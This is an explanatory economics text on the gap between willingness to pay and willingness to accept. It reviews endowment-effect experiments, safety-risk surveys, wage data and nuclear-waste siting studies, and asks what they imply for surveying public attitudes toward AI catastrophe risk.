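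In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler tested this explanation by combining the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They kept answers anonymous, used a price rule that rewards honest answers, trained people at length in how the rule works and gave them paid practice. The gap for mugs disappeared, and they concluded that gaps in earlier experiments were not good evidence of loss aversion. The price rule cannot have removed the gap by itself, because the random-price experiment of 1990 also rewarded honest answers and still found a large gap.

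The practice rounds used lotteries, which became the subject of a long dispute. In a comment, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) showed a significant and persistent gap in the unpublished data from those rounds. When they ran the procedure themselves, they again found a clear gap for lotteries but none for mugs.

Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had never claimed to remove the gap for lotteries, but conceded that two sentences of their abstract might mislead if read alone. Participants had no practice before the 14 lottery rounds, because those rounds were the practice, and a substantial number stated irrational prices. Sellers and buyers also seemed to hold different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out, so they may not have been pricing the same thing. In the published version of the reply,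 Plott and Zeiler (2011) maintained that all the mug data reject the endowment effect and linked the gap for lotteries to unstable attitudes toward uncertainty.

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried and failed to replicate the original finding of no gap for mugs under the procedure. Two other groups have reported no gap, so it is an open question whether training reliably removes the gap even for mugs.

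The lottery results are more relevant to AI, because a person who accepts a chance of catastrophe in exchange for benefits is taking a gamble. Both sides agree that a gap appears for lotteries but disagree about whether it reflects what people want or what they believe. If Plott and Zeiler are right about beliefs, a respondent asked to accept an added 1% risk from AI may imagine a greater danger than one offered its removal, even though both read the same figure. A survey could check this by asking each group afterwards how likely they think the catastrophe is.

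### Trading experience

In the 1990 experiments, the gap did not shrink over four or five rounds of trading. The economist John List studied people with far more practice than a few classroom rounds provide. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he went to a sports-card show and gave people one of two collectibles of similar value for filling in a questionnaire. He then offered to swap it for the other. Since chance determined which one a person received, about half should have wanted to swap. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors. Visitors who often traded cards swapped at about the same rate as the dealers, while only about 7% of the less experienced visitors swapped.

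People who part with their possessions easily may be more likely to become dealers. List addressed this in a later study by giving randomly chosen people more trading experience, and they also became more willing to trade. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), he repeated the swap with mugs and chocolate bars. Dealers again traded about as often as standard theory predicts, although their experience was with cards. They seem to have learned a general willingness to trade, not just the value of particular cards.

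Two older experiments involve goods that people do not normally trade. In one, people could pay to avoid tasting a very bitter liquid or accept money to taste it. The gap was no longer statistically significant after repeated auctions, but Kahneman and his co-authors point out that the median seller's price was still 2.6 times the median buyer's. In the other, which concerned the number of trees in a park, the ratio of average prices was as high as 77 when the questions were hypothetical. It fell to 6.1 in the first auction that could involve real payments, and repeating the auction lowered it only to 5.6. A survey about AI catastrophe is always hypothetical, so very high ratios would be weak evidence of what people would demand if a payment were real.

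### Whether loss-averse people have larger gaps

If loss aversion causes the gap, the people with the largest gaps should be the most loss-averse. Chapman and colleagues tested this with 4,000 American adults in nationally representative samples. Each person set a selling price and a buying price for the same lottery tickets, such as one with a 50% chance of paying about $10. On average, people demanded 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. About 58% asked more than they would pay, 12% named the same price for both and 30% asked less, though the last figure could be as low as 15% because the price lists were coarse. The median ratio of WTA to WTP was only 1.18, but a minority with very high ratios raised the average to 2.07.

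The researchers measured loss aversion separately, for example by finding how large a loss a person would risk for an equal chance of a fixed gain. On two of their three measures, loss aversion had no significant relation to the gap. On the third, more loss-averse people had slightly smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. These results held when they corrected for noisy answers and when they left out people who rushed or who failed attention checks.

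Other studies did find a positive link. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier found one among students at Brown University, and Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann found one in Germany for a physical object. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* also cites work in which people's choices between lotteries predict whether they will trade away a good they own. The American data contain a hint of the same link among people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test, which may explain the result at Brown. But a sample of the whole population is a better guide to how the public would answer questions about AI than a sample of students at a selective university.

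Loss aversion may also be less common than the standard account assumes. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Looming Large or Seeming Small* that around half of Americans are loss-tolerant, meaning that they will take gambles that lose money on average. If many people are also loss-tolerant about safety, an average loss weight will describe the public badly.

These findings weaken the case for loss aversion as a general explanation of the gap, but they don't rule it out for AI. The researchers chose lottery tickets and measures of loss aversion that both involved money, so that a single loss weight would apply to both. They acknowledge that people may have separate loss weights for different goods. Someone who is relaxed about losing $5 may be very averse to losing her safety, and experiments with lottery tickets can't measure that aversion.

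People who would pay a lot for a ticket were also no more likely than others to demand a lot for it; the correlation between WTP and WTA was about −0.1. If the same is true of AI, researchers could not use what people would pay for safety to identify who would demand the most to give it up, or convert one answer into the other with a fixed multiplier. They would have to ask both questions.

The paper considers another explanation that fits these results better, in which people are unsure what a good is worth and so trade cautiously. Suppose a woman thinks a ticket is worth somewhere between $3 and $6. She will not sell it for less than $6, in case it is worth that much, and she will not pay more than $3, in case it is worth no more. Her willingness to accept is then twice her willingness to pay, without any loss aversion. She is avoiding trades she might regret, and unlike the collector with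 the doubtful painting, she does not need to expect better information later.

### The order in which people think of reasons

In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan propose that the gap comes from memory, an account they call query theory. They argue that people seldom know in advance what a mug is worth to them and work it out by asking themselves questions. An owner first asks why she should keep the mug, and then why she might prefer the money. A chooser starts with the reasons for taking the money. The first question matters more because the thoughts it brings up make it harder to recall reasons for the other option, an effect that memory researchers call output interference. Owners therefore think of more reasons to value the mug, even if they care no more about losses than choosers do.

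To test it, they asked people to list their thoughts while deciding on a price. Sellers and choosers thought of different things in a different order, and the lists predicted the prices. But people who already valued the mug highly might have looked for reasons to justify that value, so the researchers also controlled the order. They asked some sellers to think first about the reasons to sell and some choosers to think first about the reasons to want the mug. Reversing the usual order eliminated the endowment effect. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap between people who did not own a mug.

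The second result is hard to explain by loss aversion alone, since people who own nothing have no mug to lose. But the result does not show that the order in which people consider their reasons is the only cause of the gap outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them what to think about first. Order may also be one way loss aversion works, if a person who fears losing something naturally begins with the reasons to keep it.

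### From mugs to AI

None of these experiments were about AI, and their stakes were a few dollars. Any prediction about a catastrophe is therefore an inference from their results, and it depends on what causes the gap.

If the gap comes from inexperience, it should be large for AI and stay large. List's dealers had made many trades and seen how they turned out, but nobody can practise accepting a risk of human extinction. Even people who live with such a risk for years without a catastrophe learn little about whether the benefits were worth it. The dealers' habits carried over from cards to mugs, so professional traders might show a smaller gap than other people, but no one has tested whether those habits extend to decisions about survival.

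Caution under uncertainty also predicts a large gap, because the value of a change in AI risk is much harder to judge than the value of a lottery ticket. Experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and the benefits to be weighed against it do not yet exist. If caution is the cause, the gap should narrow as the evidence improves. Query theory predicts that changing the order of a survey's questions should narrow the gap without better evidence. Respondents who list the benefits of AI before its dangers should demand less to accept the risk than those who list the dangers first. A pollster could test this cheaply by assigning the order at random.

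Loss aversion does not always lead people to favor safety, because they can feel either the safety or the benefits as the loss. Suppose the person from the worked example, whose welfare is 7 − 1/c, is choosing between world A and world B, which offers double the consumption but carries a one-off 5% risk that everyone dies. Without loss aversion, she would choose B from either starting point. With a loss weight of 2, she stays in whichever world she starts in, because the danger counts double if she starts in A and the lost consumption counts double if she starts in B.

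People may also be less reluctant to give up AI benefits that they don't have yet. Kahneman and his co-authors had the impression from informal pilot studies that the endowment effect was weaker when people received only a chance of getting a good, or a right to receive it later, than when they had the good in hand. If so, people should resist losing an AI tool they use every day more than forgoing a cure that a company has promised for the next decade.

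The small stakes matter because loss aversion and the income effect reinforce each other when the risk is large. The calculation for the same person takes two equations, in which d is the risk, c′ is her new consumption and u(c′) is the welfare it gives her. If she is safe and accepts the risk, a catastrophe costs her 6 units of welfare, which count double, and otherwise she gains from the extra consumption:

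(1 − d)(u(c′) − 6) = 2 × 6d

If she already faces the risk and pays to remove it, she gains her life in the cases where she would have died. In all other cases she only loses consumption, which counts double:

d × u(c′) = 2(1 − d)(6 − u(c′))

| One-off risk | WTP, share of yearly consumption | WTA, share of yearly consumption | WTA/WTP | WTA/WTP without loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 1.2% | 4.1 | 1.01 |
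| 1% | 2.9% | 14% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 13% | 171% | 13 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 24% | No amount | None | 5.3 |

For a tiny risk, the ratio is close to 4, as the mug formula predicts when people feel both sides of the trade as losses. At a 5% risk it is 13, which is more than the product of the two effects. No rise in consumption can compensate her for a risk above 7.7%, down from 14.3%.

A loss weight that only doubles the price of a mug could lead a person who would otherwise accept a 10% risk for triple consumption to refuse any sum. The loss weight is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the calculation, and experiments with a $6 mug cannot establish how large it is for human survival.

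## Surveys on health and safety risks

The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is usually wider in surveys about health or safety risks than in experiments where students sell mugs. Its exact size is uncertain because many people refuse to accept more danger at any price, and there is no agreed way to count these refusals.

### The average gap

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 208 comparisons of WTA with WTP from 45 studies. The average ratio of WTA to WTP was 7.2, but the median was 2.6, because a few comparisons had very large ratios. Both figures exclude the largest ratio, 2,858, which came from the first round of an experiment by Shogren and colleagues on food contaminated with salmonella.

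| Type of good | Average WTA/WTP | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Public and non-market goods, such as clear air | 10.4 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods, such as mugs | 2.9 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 25 |
| Getting money or goods sooner or later | 2.0 | 39 |

The ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay rises as the good becomes less like something people buy in a shop. The figure for health and safety is uncertain because all 32 comparisons come from five studies, including the one on contaminated food and Timothy McDaniels's 1992 study of car safety. Its margin of error runs from about 5.6 to 14.5.

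Horowitz and McConnell also checked whether poor methods had produced the high ratios, and mostly concluded that they had not. Studies with real payments had lower ratios in most of their calculations, but the estimated difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Studies using methods that reward honest answers had higher ratios. Students had lower ratios than other people for everything except ordinary goods, so classroom experiments probably understate the gap a survey of the public would find. Together, these features explained only about a fifth of the variation between comparisons.

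Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, repeated the earlier review with research up to early 2012. Their average ratio was 3.3 for all goods, 5.1 for health and safety and 6.2 for environmental goods. Part of the drop since the earlier review may be because they averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme results less influence. For example, ratios of 2, 2 and 50 have an ordinary average of 18 but average about 6 on a logarithmic scale. Tunçel and Hammitt confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary goods and for students, and that hypothetical questions cannot explain all of it. They also found a smaller gap among people with experience of valuing the good in real markets, which fits List's results with card dealers.

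For health care alone, the ratio is lower still, between about 1.6 and 1.9 in pooled results from 13 studies. Many of those studies valued small and familiar things, such as an hour of informal care or a visit to a doctor. The studies of road, job and product safety in Tunçel and Hammitt's group generally found larger ratios. A ratio of about 5 is the best available average for health and safety together, but it is probably too high for routine medical services and too low for protection from accidents.

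### Household chemicals

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper looked at a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet cleaner. The interviewer explained that misuse caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and poisoning from inhaling the spray, with 15 injuries of each kind for every 10,000 bottles. Shoppers then said how much more they would pay for a safer version, and what discount they would need if each risk rose to 16 injuries per 10,000 bottles.

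Most shoppers would not buy the riskier product at any discount. When a shopper refused it even for free, the interviewer asked how much she would have to be paid to use it, and most still named no figure. In an earlier trial run, the researchers had tried a rise of five injuries of each kind, but almost everyone refused.

| Product and household | Refused at any price | WTP to remove one injury of each kind per 10,000 | WTA for one more of each kind, if not refused | WTA/WTP |
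|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 77% | $0.21 | $2.86 | 14 |
| Insecticide, young children | 68% | $0.37 | $3.19 | 9 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | 62% | $0.13 | $5.52 | 42 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | 74% | $0.20 | $1.28 | 6 |

The last two rows show how misleading it can be to leave out refusals. Among buyers of toilet cleaner, parents of young children were more likely than others to refuse the added risk outright. Their $1.28 average covers only the quarter who were willing to trade, which makes parents seem to demand much less than other people do.

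The ratios in the table are also too high if the first injuries removed are worth the most. They come from dividing the WTP for removing five injuries of each kind by five, but WTP did not rise in proportion to the cut. Shoppers without young children would pay $1.04 to reduce the insecticide's risks from 15 to 10 and only 34 cents more to reduce them to 5. Removing one injury cannot be worth more than removing five, so these shoppers' WTP for the first injury of each kind is at most $1.04, and their ratio is at least 2.8. For the other three groups, in the order of the table, the ratio is at least 1.7, 8.5 and 1.3. Even with these lower bounds, every group has a gap, but in two groups it could be small among people who named a price.

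The same shoppers would pay much more to eliminate the insecticide's risks than to reduce them by an equal amount. They offered 34 cents to cut the risks from 10 to 5, and another $2.41 to cut them from 5 to zero. A survey that asks what people would pay to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe will therefore probably find a higher WTP, and a narrower gap between WTP and WTA, than one that offers an equal reduction but leaves some risk.

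Viscusi and colleagues suspected that people exaggerate any increase in a risk they have grown used to. If so, the high prices may partly reflect mistaken beliefs, as Plott and Zeiler suggest for lotteries. The experiment did not test this, because nobody asked the shoppers how large they thought the increase was.

### Accidents at work and on the road

Shelby Gerking, Menno de Haan and William Schulze found a narrower gap in a 1988 survey about fatal accidents at work. In Horowitz and McConnell's summary, 871 members of the public would pay $665 on average to move one step down a scale of risk and would accept about $1,700 to move one step up, a ratio of 2.56. Respondents chose their answers from sums of money printed on a card. The highest sum on such a card limits what respondents can demand, which may have kept the ratio down.

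Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005), in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, tried harder than most researchers to prevent misunderstanding. They report on a national survey in New Zealand in 1997 and 1998, in which interviewers spent about 45 minutes with each person at home. In the first half, people prepared by thinking about different injuries, comparing their household's risk on the roads with the average for their region, and considering what else they could buy with sums from NZ$20 to NZ$5,000.

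They then imagined that their household had to move. Area X had the same living costs and road risks as their present home. Area Y had lower living costs, but the risk that a member of the household would be killed or injured on the roads was 20% higher. A computer changed the difference in costs after each choice until the person found it hard to choose, and that difference was the person's yearly WTA. The WTP question had the same form, with a third area that was safer and more expensive. Because the household had to move, nobody could favor an area just to avoid the trouble of moving.

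Among the 510 people who considered both a 20% cut and a 20% rise in risk, the median WTA was $2,250 a year and the median WTP was $275, a ratio of 8.2. Several checks suggest that the answers were not arbitrary. Neither the first sum shown nor the order of the questions significantly affected them. Another 501 people considered a 50% cut in risk, and their median WTP was $600, so WTP rose roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk. Guria and colleagues conclude that loss aversion, or something like it, is a real feature of people's preferences about road safety.

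Some economists would reject even results as careful as these. Jerry Hausman, whose criticism the OECD summarizes in a review of survey methods, believes that respondents make up their answers on the spot. He sees the gap between WTA and WTP as one reason to distrust such surveys altogether. The New Zealand results partly answer him, because people who invent figures at random would not offer about twice as much for two and a half times the safety. But people who answer consistently might still act differently with real money.

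### How to count a refusal

Most analysts report an average, but an average can't be calculated when some answers are "no amount". Suppose ten people would each pay $100 to remove a risk. Seven would accept the same risk for $100, $150, $200, $200, $300, $300 and $500, and the other three would refuse any sum.

| Treatment of the three refusals | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $250 (average of seven) | 2.5 |
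| Count each as $1,000 | $475 (average of ten) | 4.8 |
| Count each as $10,000 | $3,175 (average of ten) | 32 |
| Rank them above every sum and take the median | $300 | 3 |
| Treat them as infinite and take the average | Infinite | None |

All five rows describe the same ten people. Leaving out the three who refused means assuming they would have answered like the other seven, although they object most strongly. A cap keeps them in the average, but the result then depends largely on the cap the analyst chooses. The median needs no cap because it depends only on the ranking, and it is the best single figure as long as fewer than half the sample refuse.

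The New Zealand data show the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 510 people, more than 90 said that no saving would make them choose the more dangerous area. The researchers recorded each of these refusals as 999999 and later capped all answers at $20,000. That gives an average WTA of $6,280 and an average WTP of $1,672, a ratio of 3.8. More than half of the $6,280 comes from the refusals. If the average WTP is left unchanged, excluding the refusals would lower the average WTA to about $3,300 and the ratio to about 2, while a cap of $100,000 would raise the ratio to at least 12. The ratio of the averages could therefore be about 2 or at least 12, depending on how the refusals are treated. The median ratio is 8.2.

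In other surveys, most people refuse, so even the median cannot be calculated. This happened with all four groups of shoppers in Greensboro and in a British safety survey that Michael Jones-Lee and two colleagues published in 1985, in which 81% of respondents would never accept the added risk. Horowitz and McConnell therefore left the British survey out of their averages, but they kept two other studies that had dropped refusals, including the one on household chemicals. As a result, their average of 10.1 for health and safety mainly describes people who were willing to trade, and it understates the gap in the population as a whole.

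Answers of zero cause similar trouble in willingness-to-pay questions. In New Zealand, 89 of the 510 people would pay no more than $10 a year to cut their household's road risk by 20%. Some may have had little interest in the extra safety, while others may have objected to paying for it. An analyst who drops refusals as protests but keeps every zero as sincere lowers the averages for both willingness to accept and willingness to pay. The fairest practice is to report the shares of refusals and zeros separately, alongside the median of all answers.

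### Why people refuse

Guria and colleagues suggest that some people may refuse any amount of money as a protest, because they object to a government agency exposing them to more danger when its job is to keep them safe. People who think they already pay too much tax can protest in the same way by offering nothing for extra safety. If this is right, refusals should be rarer when nobody appears to be imposing the risk. About 18% of people refused in New Zealand, where they were choosing between places to live, compared with 62% to 77% of the shoppers in Greensboro. That fits the explanation, but the two surveys differ in many other ways, and a shopper gives up very little by refusing a $2 bottle of toilet cleaner.

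Blame may matter even to someone with no complaint against the government. Guria and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to pay for a small cut in risk may think mainly about how unlikely an accident is. When deciding whether to take money to bear more risk, she may instead imagine the accident and how she would feel if she had caused it for the payment. She might turn down the money to avoid that feeling, and a larger sum might not change her mind.

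The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers a moral explanation. He argues that people hold some values sacred, including human life, and find it offensive to weigh them against money. He calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off. A respondent who sees the question this way objects to naming any price, so a better survey would not uncover a hidden one. Tetlock contrasts this with a tragic trade-off, in which both sides are sacred, as when a hospital can save only one of two patients. People find such choices painful but accept that someone has to make them.

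A refusal may also be literally true, in that no sum would leave the person as well off as before, but this is hard to believe for the risks in these surveys. Standard theory allows it when the risk of death is large, as in the example where no rise in consumption compensates for a risk above 14.3%. The shoppers, however, already used similar products, which they had just heard caused 15 injuries of each type per 10,000 bottles. If they accepted that risk to clean a toilet, it is hard to see why no sum would persuade them to accept 16. Guria and colleagues note that most people know cars are more dangerous than public transport and drive anyway, because it is quicker or more comfortable. Many of the people who refused must make similar trades every day without thinking of them as putting a price on their safety.

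When people refuse any payment to accept a small risk, the refusal is more plausibly explained by protest, fear of blame or moral objection than by the lack of a sufficient price. But this does not justify dropping these answers. A person who objects to a risk on moral grounds may vote against it just as firmly as one who has calculated that it leaves her worse off. A refusal is therefore good evidence that someone opposes a proposal, even when it reveals little about how much the added risk would harm her.

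### When the risk is a catastrophe

None of these surveys asked about AI, and their ratios are hard to transfer to an AI catastrophe, most obviously because the changes in risk they covered were so small. The people in Greensboro considered one extra injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, and changes in road risk are often as small as 3 in 100,000. The income effect is negligible at that scale, so nearly all of the measured gap must come from something else, such as loss aversion or protest. For a large risk of extinction, the income effect would widen the gap as well.

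People may also respond too weakly to the size of the risk. Shoppers without young children would pay 65 cents to remove five injuries of each kind from the toilet cleaner, but only 84 cents to remove ten. If answers about AI are equally insensitive, people could name similar sums for a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance. A survey can detect this by asking different groups about different risks, as the New Zealand researchers did with their 20% and 50% cuts.

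The risks in these surveys were also largely private. Viscusi and colleagues excluded concern for strangers by telling shoppers that their purchase would not make other households safer. The New Zealand question covered only the respondent's household, and anyone who disliked the dangerous area could choose another. No one can move away from a risk of human extinction, and a person who accepts it on behalf of her country also accepts it for people who would refuse. This could make refusals more common, since she may feel entitled to risk her own life but not her neighbours'. In Horowitz and McConnell's review, the average ratio was almost the same for public goods as for health and safety, which suggests that sharing a good does not by itself widen the gap, although the public goods they reviewed were things like hunting permits and the number of trees in a park.

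Finally, people know what road accidents are like. The New Zealand interviewers could describe a change as 20% more than a household's usual risk because the household had years of driving experience to judge it by. People have no comparable experience of AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about the starting level of risk, so "20% more than usual" would mean something different to each respondent.

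Refusals are likely to be common in AI surveys too, but people may refuse for different reasons than they did with toilet cleaner. Some may refuse a high risk of extinction because no amount would compensate them for it. A researcher could identify these people by lowering the risk in steps. They should name a price once the risk is low enough, whereas someone who objects to the trade itself should still refuse at 1 in a million.

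Changing the benefit is a less decisive test. Accepting a risk to everyone's life in return for higher incomes looks like a taboo trade-off, while accepting it for a cancer cure is closer to a tragic one because the cure also saves lives. Tetlock's account therefore predicts that fewer people will refuse the trade when it offers a cure. Jones's model predicts the same, because extra years of life keep their value when extra money no longer does. To distinguish the two explanations, a survey that offers a cure would also have to vary the risk.

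## Evidence from wages and from hazardous-facility siting

Workers who change jobs make real trades between money and danger, whereas survey respondents only imagine them. In American wage data, the extra pay workers get for taking on a risk looks about the same as the pay they give up to avoid one of the same size. Residents of towns asked to host nuclear waste respond very differently, and in one Swiss village an offer of money made them less willing to accept the waste.

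### Two directions of job change

A man who leaves an office job for a logging crew takes on a higher risk of death and expects more pay. The extra pay he accepts helps estimate his WTA. If he later returns to office work at a lower wage, the pay he gives up helps estimate his WTP. His reference state is his current job, so it changes each time he changes jobs.

US agencies base their value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly on the extra pay in dangerous jobs, which looks like a WTA if the worker's alternative is a safe job. If Horowitz and McConnell's average WTA/WTP ratio of 7.2 applied to wages, a VSL of $7 million would imply a WTP of only about $1 million, and many safety rules would fail a cost–benefit test that used the lower figure.

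Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, looked for a gap between the two measures among 2,036 American men, using data from every second year of a long-running survey between 1993 and 2001. They sorted jobs into 720 combinations of industry and occupation and used official records of deaths at work to estimate the risk in each. The average was about 6 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. Of the men who changed jobs, about 51% moved to lower-risk jobs and 46% to higher-risk ones.

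Their preferred method tests whether a man's wage growth speeds up when his risk rises faster than before. This removes the effects of fixed traits, such as skill, and of his usual rate of wage growth. Across all job changes, an added risk of 1 in 100,000 was associated with a wage about 0.15% higher, which implies a VSL of $7.7 million in 2001 dollars. The researchers then separated moves to riskier jobs from moves to safer ones.

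| Method | Measure of risk | VSL from riskier moves (WTA) | VSL from safer moves (WTP) | 95% interval for WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | One year | $6.5 million | $6.6 million | −1.0 to 2.8 |
| Preferred | Three-year average | $7.1 million | $12.7 million | −0.3 to 1.4 |
| No adjustment for usual wage growth | One year | $10.4 million | $5.8 million | −1.5 to 5.0 |
| No adjustment for usual wage growth | Three-year average | $10.1 million | $8.7 million | −0.6 to 3.0 |
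| Adjusted for which men change jobs | One year | $9.5 million | $5.6 million | −1.7 to 5.1 |
| Adjusted for which men change jobs | Three-year average | $16.3 million | $8.0 million | −1.2 to 5.4 |

Four more comparisons use only the years in which men moved. WTA was higher in seven of the ten comparisons and about 17% higher on average, but the difference was never statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Only three of the 20 separate VSLs are statistically distinguishable from zero, and if WTP might be zero, the ratio of WTA to WTP could be almost any size. The two comparisons that use the preferred method and three-year averages are the most informative, because WTP is clearly above zero in both. In these, estimated WTA is only a little over half of WTP, the reverse of the usual gap, and the true ratio is probably below 1.5. The data are hard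 to reconcile with the ratios of 5 or more that safety surveys find, though they don't prove that WTA and WTP are equal.

### The workers who stay put

A man will take a riskier job only if the raise is at least his WTA, so the raise he gets may exceed his WTA. Similarly, the pay he gives up for a safer job may be less than his WTP. Kniesner and colleagues note that their estimates are therefore an upper bound on WTA and a lower bound on WTP. Among men who change jobs, the true gap between WTA and WTP should be even smaller than estimated.

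Data on job changers leave out the men who don't move. Suppose every employer pays $350 more a year for an added risk of 5 in 100,000. A man who would demand $600 to take on that risk but give up only $200 to remove it will stay in whichever job he starts in, like the person who stays in whichever of worlds A and B she starts in. His ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay is 3. But the men who do move gain or lose exactly $350, so the ratio estimated from their pay is 1 however many workers are like him.

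Employers pay different premiums for the same risk, so a worker who searches long enough might find a risky job that pays $700 more, or a safe one that pays only $150 less. Gary Solon argued in 1986 that such job changes would make WTA look larger than WTP. The lack of a clear pattern of this kind is some evidence against a large gap between the two, but the strength of that evidence depends on how widely pay varies for the same risk.

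Workers who would refuse a dangerous job at any wage are also missing from wage data, because employers hire someone else. A survey can record their refusals.

Some critics doubt that wages compensate workers for danger. Peter Dorman and Les Boden call the idea a myth in *Risk without reward* (2023), and *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) applies their criticism to a newspaper's claim that workers demand higher wages for riskier jobs. Kniesner and colleagues report one result that fits this view: among men who did not change jobs, the estimated VSL was either statistically insignificant or negative. That may only be because risk varies much less for these men, which leaves little variation to estimate from. But if the critics are right, the similarity of the two VSLs means little, since neither measures what workers think their safety is worth.

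### Whether the same reasons apply to AI

Kniesner and colleagues suggest that workers might show no gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept because they choose jobs repeatedly, notice hazards for themselves and can move to either riskier or safer jobs. This fits List's finding that experienced traders are more willing to swap, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophe.

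The researchers also compare their result to Plott and Zeiler's experiments, which found a gap for lotteries, although the researchers describe them as finding none for lotteries or mugs. The lottery result matters here because a small risk of death is more like a lottery than a mug.

They also suggest that the risks are too small to make workers feel much attachment to safety. A worker's yearly risk may rise from 1 in 25,000 to 2 in 25,000, whereas someone who sells a mug is certain to lose it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the New Zealand road survey found a large gap for similarly small risks. The explanation would also be of little use for AI, because a 1% chance of catastrophe is about 160 times the average yearly risk in the jobs studied.

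Sorting matters most for a risk imposed on everyone. Suppose a mine needs 100 workers from a town of 1,000 adults, of whom 100 would accept the job's risk for $300 a year, 800 would demand $2,000 and 100 would refuse any sum. The mine can fill its jobs by paying $300. If it exposed the whole town to the same risk and paid everyone $300, 900 people would consider themselves worse off. An AI catastrophe would likewise affect the people who object most to the risk, and a VSL estimated from wages gives little weight to their objections.

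### A village asked to take nuclear waste

The siting of hazardous facilities is a closer precedent for AI, because a single decision exposes a whole community to a small chance of disaster. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, studied the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, a candidate site for a nuclear-waste repository. In 1993, shortly before a referendum, interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would vote for or against the repository at a town meeting. Residents were to assume that Nagra, the organization responsible for Switzerland's nuclear waste, had proposed the village after exploratory drilling, and that the federal parliament had agreed after experts examined the plan.

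About half (50.8%) said they would accept it. When the interviewers repeated the question but added that parliament had decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%. According to *Crowding-out* (2013), a summary of the research, acceptance also fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey of 206 residents.

At least a quarter of the villagers accepted the repository without money but rejected it with money, which neither the income effect nor loss aversion predicts. Someone who would accept the repository for nothing has a WTA of zero or less, so any payment should leave her at least as willing to accept it.

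Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered whether residents were holding out for more money. The first offers ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 per person a year, and larger offers did not win significantly more support. Interviewers then raised the offer to residents who had refused, in some cases to $8,700, but only one of those residents accepted.

Residents might also have taken the money as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought. When the researchers asked them directly, only about 6% saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. This test is less convincing because people don't always know what changed their minds.

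Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favor motivation crowding-out as the explanation, in which payment weakens people's sense of civic duty. The idea goes back to Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying blood donors makes them less willing to give. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow disagreed, assuming that the effect of a payment simply adds to that of altruism. Suppose a villager values avoiding the repository's worry and risk at $5,000 a year, and doing her duty at $6,000 a year. She accepts the repository without payment. An offer of $2,000 a year makes her more willing if it leaves her sense of duty intact, but if it destroys that sense, the offer is $3,000 too low and she refuses.

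In this example, an offer above $5,000 would regain her support. Almost nobody in the village changed their mind, which suggests that residents either put the cost of the repository to them far above $5,000 or objected to the payment itself, as Tetlock's account of taboo trade-offs would predict.

The design may have exaggerated the effect, because the same people answered both questions one after the other. A resident who has just agreed to take the waste for her country's sake may want to show that nobody can buy her vote. Putting each question to a separate group would avoid this.

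### Where compensation has worked

Kunreuther and Easterling (1996) conclude in *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities* that payment can win public acceptance for less threatening facilities, such as landfills and prisons, but has serious limits for more feared ones. A 1975 Massachusetts law, for instance, promised a dollar a ton to any community that hosted a regional plant for recovering resources from waste. Haverhill agreed at first and then withdrew after opposition, but North Andover approved the plant almost unanimously two years later.

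Public support for storing nuclear waste in Nevada was much harder to win. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents about a repository at Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Offering rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition.

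These sums were large by labor-market standards. If workers accept an added risk of death of 5 in 100,000 for $350 a year, their VSL is $7 million. At that rate, $5,000 a year would compensate someone for an added yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400, more than ten times the average in the jobs Kniesner and colleagues studied. Either Nevadans thought the repository was more dangerous than that, or they were worried about something the money could not compensate for.

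Acceptance in the survey depended especially on how serious people thought the risk was to future generations, who would get nothing from a rebate paid to people alive today. It also depended on whether people trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that strict federal standards and local control over the repository would do more to reassure residents, and that compensation should come only afterward. Easterling and Kunreuther began studying the issue on a research team hired by the State of Nevada, which opposed the repository. Still, the state's refusal to make a deal fits their findings. Congress offered a host state $10 million a year before a repository opened and $20 million a year afterward, and Nevada never took the money.

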